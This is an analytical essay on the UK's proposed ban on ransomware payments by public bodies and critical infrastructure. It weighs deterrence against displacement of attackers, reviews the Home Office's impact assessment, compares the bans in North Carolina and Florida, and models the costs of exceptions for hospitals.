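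Attackers like these resemble the "killers" in the hostage game. No refusal policy would have prevented the NotPetya attack, but paying didn't help, so its victims lost nothing by refusing. Most ransomware criminals, by contrast, have a reason to restore data after payment, since nobody would pay a gang known for not doing so. The Home Office describes them as financially motivated and mostly based in Russia and other countries that don't cooperate with British police, though their host states don't usually direct them. A ban is therefore hard to justify when the attacker is an opportunist who breaks in without checking who the victim is but restores the data when paid.

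Good backups reduce *h*, the harm from refusing, whoever the attacker is. They also make a refusal policy easier to keep, because an organisation that can restore its own files has little reason to pay for them. But they don't stop an attacker from publishing stolen data. In *On the Economics of Ransomware*, Laszka, Farhang and Grossklags (2017) modelled organisations in several industries that decide how much to invest in backups before a sophisticated attacker arrives, and asked how far investment across whole industries could deter attacks.

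### The British plan

The ban covers the public sector and critical national infrastructure, such as power stations and transport hubs, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026). Zorz (2026), in *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs*, adds that it will also apply when attackers only steal data and threaten to publish it, and that organisations that pay will face sanctions, including fines.

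Medium and large organisations will have to report ransomware attacks within 72 hours and again after 28 days. Those outside the ban may still pay, but CircleID's *UK Proposes Ransomware Payment Ban for Public Services and Critical Infrastructure* says they must tell the government within 24 hours of paying. The government had earlier planned to make victims give notice before paying, so that officials could block payments that would breach sanctions, but it has dropped that requirement (Martin, 2026, *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*).

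None of this was law when the government announced it. The details were due a week later in a National Cyber Action Plan, and the ban is to be part of a National Security Bill. On 4 December, CircleID reported that the plan was still to come and that none of the requirements was in force.

The government makes the standard argument for refusal, that criminals will stop attacking British public services once they learn those services don't pay ransoms. British police can't easily deter ransomware gangs the way the FBI deterred kidnappers, because they can't arrest a gang in Russia.

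The ban also extends an existing rule that public bodies may not use central government money for ransoms. The Home Office estimated that a ban of this kind would cover about 12,500 public bodies and 26,700 infrastructure operators. The second figure is rough, because the Home Office assumed that operators make up 1% of private organisations.

The Home Office's *Government response to ransomware legislative proposals* (2025) reports that 72% of survey respondents in a public consultation supported the ban and 60% thought it would deter attacks on the organisations it covers. Among respondents from those organisations, 79% expected deterrence, compared with 54% of the rest. People chose whether to respond, and few of them probably had much direct knowledge of how gangs pick victims, so these figures are a better measure of support for the ban than of its likely effect.

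### Deterrence without displacement

The January 2025 assessment rates the risk that banning some organisations from paying would push attacks onto others as low, "due to the opportunistic nature of ransomware attacks". Yet it also predicts that the ban will deter criminals from attacking the organisations it covers, and says that a criminal's belief that a victim will pay is a key factor in the decision to attack.

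These assumptions are in tension. A ban can deter attackers who choose victims by their willingness to pay, but those attackers can move to other victims. Attackers who don't choose this way won't move, but they will keep attacking hospitals. Suppose covered organisations receive 100 attacks a year, 20 of them from selective attackers with limited time. The ban can deter at most those 20, and the attackers may make all 20 elsewhere instead.

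Only one kind of attacker would give the Home Office both results it expects.

| How the attacker chooses | Does a ban protect the organisations it covers? | Do attacks move to others? |
|---|---|---|
| Researches victims before breaking in | Yes, if he can tell who is covered | Yes, if other victims are worth the effort |
| Breaks in anywhere, then decides whom to extort | Partly, if he can tell who is covered | Only if he was previously too busy to extort everyone |
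| Breaks in anywhere and extorts everyone | No, unless his total income falls enough | No |
| Wants damage or intelligence | No | No |

An attacker in the second row might discover that he has broken into a British hospital, decide that extorting it isn't worth the trouble and move on. If he already had time to extort everyone else whose network he entered, nobody else would be worse off. This may describe some attackers, but the assessment doesn't argue that it describes most of them. He could also still steal the hospital's patient records and sell them.

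The assessment's evidence section is less definite. It says that criminals who give up on infrastructure may attack other British sectors, but that this would still be an improvement because those attacks would do less damage to critical services. This is a reasonable defence of the ban, since an attack that moves from a hospital to a furniture shop probably does less harm, and one that moves abroad does Britain none. But the defence depends on attackers being selective, which contradicts the assessment's low rating for displacement.

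### Whether attackers would notice

Jamie MacColl, who studies cyber security at the research institute RUSI, calls ransomware a largely opportunistic crime in RUSI's *Businesses banned from paying hackers’ ransoms to target cybercrime* (2025). He doubts that most criminals would change how they operate because of a limited British ban on payments, and thinks a full ban would probably be needed to get their attention.

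Participants in a RUSI workshop in early 2025 had similar doubts, according to Zorz. They pointed out that British victims are probably only a single-digit percentage of the world's total. Suppose the figure is 5%, the ban covers a tenth of those victims, and 22% of victims everywhere pay. If the covered organisations used to pay at that rate and now all obey the law, the payment rate for a gang that attacks at random falls from 22% to 21.9%. A ban on all British payments would lower it only to 20.9%.

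In the tipping-point model, a fall of a tenth of a percentage point would drive out almost no attackers. Some attackers would continue even if every victim refused to pay. The Home Office notes that criminals can sell stolen data or use it for fraud, and if that brings in more than an attack costs, they profit without a ransom.

So a ban has to work mainly by getting attackers to recognise covered organisations and skip them. If one victim in 200 is covered, checking every victim before attacking is worthwhile only if a check takes less than 1/200 of the effort of an attack. Under a full British ban, with one victim in 20 covered, a check could take ten times as much effort and still be worthwhile. Checking would also be easier, because the attacker would need to know only which country the victim is in. This supports MacColl's view that a full ban would be more noticeable, even though it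 would barely affect a gang that never checks.

The government has made it harder for attackers to check whether a victim is barred from paying. Martin quotes a BBC report that officials will tell organisations if they count as critical infrastructure but, for security reasons, won't publish a definitive list. A government spokesperson didn't respond when asked how the ban would deter attackers who can't tell.

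Anyone can recognise a hospital or a council, so the lack of a public list of covered organisations matters mostly for private companies, which it could help or hurt. Suppose an attack costs a gang 15% of the average ransom, and 22% of uncovered companies pay. With a public list, the gang would attack only the uncovered companies. Without one, it has to guess which companies are covered. If it thinks a given energy company is more than about 32% likely to be covered, the expected payment rate falls below 15% and it attacks no energy companies. If it thinks the chance is lower, it attacks them all, including the covered ones that a list would have protected.

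A victim could tell the attacker that the law forbids it to pay, but any company could say that, whether or not it was true. An intruder might confirm the claim by finding the government's letter among the victim's files. By then he has already broken in, though he may not yet have locked anything.

### The missing costs and benefits

The Home Office did not estimate the monetary value of any option's benefits, because it found criminals' behaviour too variable and uncertain. It estimated that the partial ban would cost £2.1 million over ten years. Nearly all of that is the government's own running costs, and the rest is the time organisations would spend reading guidance.

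It also left out the extra cost of recovering from an attack without paying, which is probably the largest cost of the ban because it includes everything victims lose by being unable to pay. The £2.1 million figure is therefore almost no help in judging whether the ban would be worthwhile.

The assessment illustrates the possible size of the benefits by valuing reductions in the likelihood of two disasters. Halving the chance of another WannaCry would be worth £4.6 million, and a 5% cut in the chance of an attack on the electricity grid in south-east England would be worth £48 million. The Home Office calls these figures illustrative. A ban on ransoms seems unlikely to make either disaster much less likely, because WannaCry spread automatically, regardless of whether NHS hospitals would pay, and the grid scenario comes from a study of malicious cyber activity in general.

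In the assessment, the Home Office uses three payment rates, 11%, 22% and 33%, to estimate how many attacks organisations would report under a mandatory system. The rates don't forecast the effects of the ban. The Home Office divides the number of attacks already reported to the regulator by the payment rate, so at the middle rate, about 656 reports a year become nearly 3,000. This calculation assumes that organisations report every attack in which they pay and no others, which is implausible.

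The rates are rough too. The lowest comes from the security company Trend Micro. The highest is the National Crime Agency's estimate of the share of British victims who "engaged with criminals", which could include victims who talked but never paid. The middle figure is halfway between them.

The rates are still useful for working out how much deterrence a ban needs. Suppose that a share *p* of covered organisations used to pay, that the ransom is a fifth of the harm, and that payment prevents all of the harm. Each attack then used to cost *h* − *p*(*h* − *c*) on average, and under the ban it costs *h*. The ban reduces total losses only if it stops more than

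*p*(1 − *c*/*h*)

of the attacks. If a fraction *q* of the harm remains even after payment, the requirement falls to *p*(1 − *c*/*h* − *q*).

| Payment rate before the ban | Attacks the ban must stop if payment prevents all the harm | If half the harm remains after payment |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 8.8% | 3.3% |
| 22% | 17.6% | 6.6% |
| 33% | 26.4% | 9.9% |

These thresholds are fairly low because most victims already refuse to pay, so the ban changes nothing for them. If a fifth of attackers are selective and all of them leave, the ban meets the threshold in five of the six cases, but if one in twenty is selective, it does so in only one. The table leaves out attacks that move to other victims and later crimes that ransoms would have funded.

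It also assumes that payers had no more to lose than other victims. Organisations probably pay when they have the most to lose, and if so, the ban would have to stop more attacks than the table indicates.

That assumption also matters for some industry research the Home Office cites. In 2023, attacks cost organisations that paid an average of $5.06 million, excluding the ransom, and those that refused $5.17 million. Taken at face value, these figures mean that paying saved about $110,000, so any larger ransom cost more than it saved, and a ban would help victims even if it deterred no attacks. But the organisations that paid may have been hit much harder than those that refused. If most of them lacked working backups, they might have lost far more than $5.17 million by refusing, and the averages would not show this. In similar research from 2022, the saving was $630,000.

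### North Carolina and Florida

Several years earlier, two American states had banned public bodies from paying ransoms. North Carolina's law, passed in November 2021, covers state agencies, cities, counties, schools and the state university, and also forbids them to communicate with attackers. *An inside look into states' efforts to ban gov't ransomware payments* (2022), published by The Record, reports a state official as saying that there were no exceptions.

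Florida's ban took effect on 1 July 2022, according to Hunton's *Florida Enacts Law Prohibiting State Agencies from Paying Cyber Ransoms*. It applies to state agencies, counties and municipalities, which must also report attacks within 12 hours. StateScoop notes that it does not cover educational institutions, unlike North Carolina's ban.

North Carolina's early figures cover the first half of 2022, when attackers hit two cities, two counties, two school districts, three colleges and a state agency. None of them paid. Government Technology reported that attacks were up on 2021 but below the 2020 peak of 17. But these ten attacks came in six months, and at that rate the full-year total would be 20, which is above the peak.

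The figures don't show that the law failed, either. Attacks were rising across the country, and the numbers are so small that a difference of a few attacks could be chance. The law was only months old, and the state's chief information officer, Jim Weaver, thought it was too early to tell whether it was deterring attackers, though he expected that it eventually would.

The law may have made little difference anyway. Allan Liska, a ransomware specialist at the security company Recorded Future, told The Record that state bodies were already among the victims least likely to pay. If few of them paid before the law, a gang would lose little by continuing to attack them and might never notice the change. Stark doubts that attackers know about individual states' laws.

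Florida would allow a better test than North Carolina's yearly totals because its ban on paying covers councils but not schools. Attacks on schools could therefore serve as a comparison. If attackers respond to the ban, the councils' share of attacks should fall. That share would fall whether attackers gave up or switched to schools, so it would be hard to tell how much of the change was deterrence and how much was displacement.

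Brett Callow, then at the security company Emsisoft, suggests that attackers might keep hitting states with bans, even if they know about them, because other states would copy the law if the attacks stopped. Kreps and Wilson's monopolist fights for the same reason, but it collects all of the later profits itself. A small gang that attacks North Carolina wastes its own time and shares the benefit with every other gang. Because of this free-rider problem, only a very large operation would have much reason to do what Callow describes.

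Liska suggests spite as a simpler motive. Lawmakers had told ransomware gangs to stay away from North Carolina, and he was surprised that the gangs hadn't attacked the state more in response.

He also describes how a ban could create a new threat. Suppose a school secretly pays through a consultancy that records the money as its monthly fee. The attackers then have proof that the school broke the law and can demand more money to keep quiet. This risk should discourage secret payment somewhat, but it also lets attackers get more money from victims who pay anyway.

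### Measuring a ban's effect

Nobody yet knows how many organisations ransomware hits. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, told Parliament in December 2026 that the government still lacked a comprehensive picture. Incidents reported to the British regulator rose from 158 in 2019 to 1,253 in 2023. There were 600 in the first three quarters of 2024, down from 895 in the same months of 2023. Reports vary so much between quarters, such as from 511 in the second quarter of 2023 to 211 in the third, that nobody could detect the effect of a ban that stopped a tenth of attacks from these figures.

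The Cabinet Office says that cyber attacks of all kinds affected 43% of British companies in 2025, a figure that doesn't separate out ransomware. It calls this a record, but the government's own survey put the share at 50% in 2024, so 43% can hardly be a record unless the two figures count different things. In the 2024 survey, 6% of the businesses attacked, or about 3% of all businesses, reported that ransomware had targeted their devices. Over 300 businesses reported ransomware voluntarily in the year before the December announcement.

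Ransomware payments had already been falling for a while, according to Zorz, so a further fall after the ban wouldn't show that it had worked.

Mandatory reporting should improve the data but complicate comparisons over time. Recorded attacks will probably rise when more organisations have to report them, even if real attacks fall. The Home Office proposed to measure success by comparing payments in the first year of reporting with payments in later years. If the ban and the reporting duty begin together, that first year will already include the ban's immediate effect, with no reliable earlier figures to compare it with. Starting the reporting duty a year before the ban would avoid this problem.

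Enforcement will affect the figures too. A covered organisation that pays illegally has a strong reason not to report the attack. The Home Office expects reputable cryptocurrency brokers to refuse such payments, but an organisation could use a disreputable one. British law already forbids payments to people under sanctions, but Martin reports that the authorities opened their first investigation into a suspected breach of the cyber sanctions only in 2026. Attackers who expect weak enforcement may keep attacking covered organisations in the hope of a secret payment.

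### When the attacker never looked

In 2024, ransomware hit Synnovis, a company that carries out blood tests and other pathology work for the NHS. By late September, two London hospital trusts had postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, and the attack had disrupted cancer treatment. Most of those harmed had no say in the company's security or its response to the attackers.

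Under a ban, patients will bear much of the harm when an attacker hits a hospital without checking whether it could pay. The hospital has to rebuild its systems without the attacker's help, which may take longer, and it faces a fine if it pays. Any deterrence will protect other organisations, most of them abroad if the attacker chooses victims at random. The Home Office accepts that attacks will continue, and that recovery will cost more, until attackers learn that the covered sectors don't pay. If attackers never check, it is unclear when that will happen.

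A government that bans hospitals from paying ransoms has good reason to help them cope with the consequences. Liska called the American bans "all stick and no carrot", and North Carolina's law came with no extra money for security. Britain announced £90 million alongside its ban, but that is for small and medium-sized businesses, most of which will still be free to pay. The government had also allocated £154 million to cyber defences in its Budget. Money for hospital backups would reduce the harm from every kind of attacker, including those that no ban can deter.

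The other way to protect patients is to let hospitals pay in an emergency. In the consultation, 43% of respondents favoured exceptions and 40% opposed them. Those in favour mostly worried about critical services, national security and threats to life. Jarvis later said there would be "national security exemptions", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Ransomware Payment Ban to Come with Exemptions, Security Minster Say* (2025). In North Carolina, the consultant Ron Pierce predicted that officials would break the law if attackers disabled an emergency call centre.

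An exception for threats to life would encourage selective attackers to threaten lives, so its value depends on how many additional attacks it attracts. Suppose an attack would do £50 million of harm to a hospital that refuses to pay a £1 million ransom. If payment prevented all the harm, the exception would save £49 million each time the hospital was hit by an attacker who never checked whether victims could pay. At £1 million in ransom each, 49 additional attacks would cancel that saving.

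But a hospital that pays still has to cancel operations while it restores its systems. If half the harm remains after payment, paying costs £26 million in total and saves only £24 million. Each additional attack also costs £26 million, so just one would outweigh the saving.
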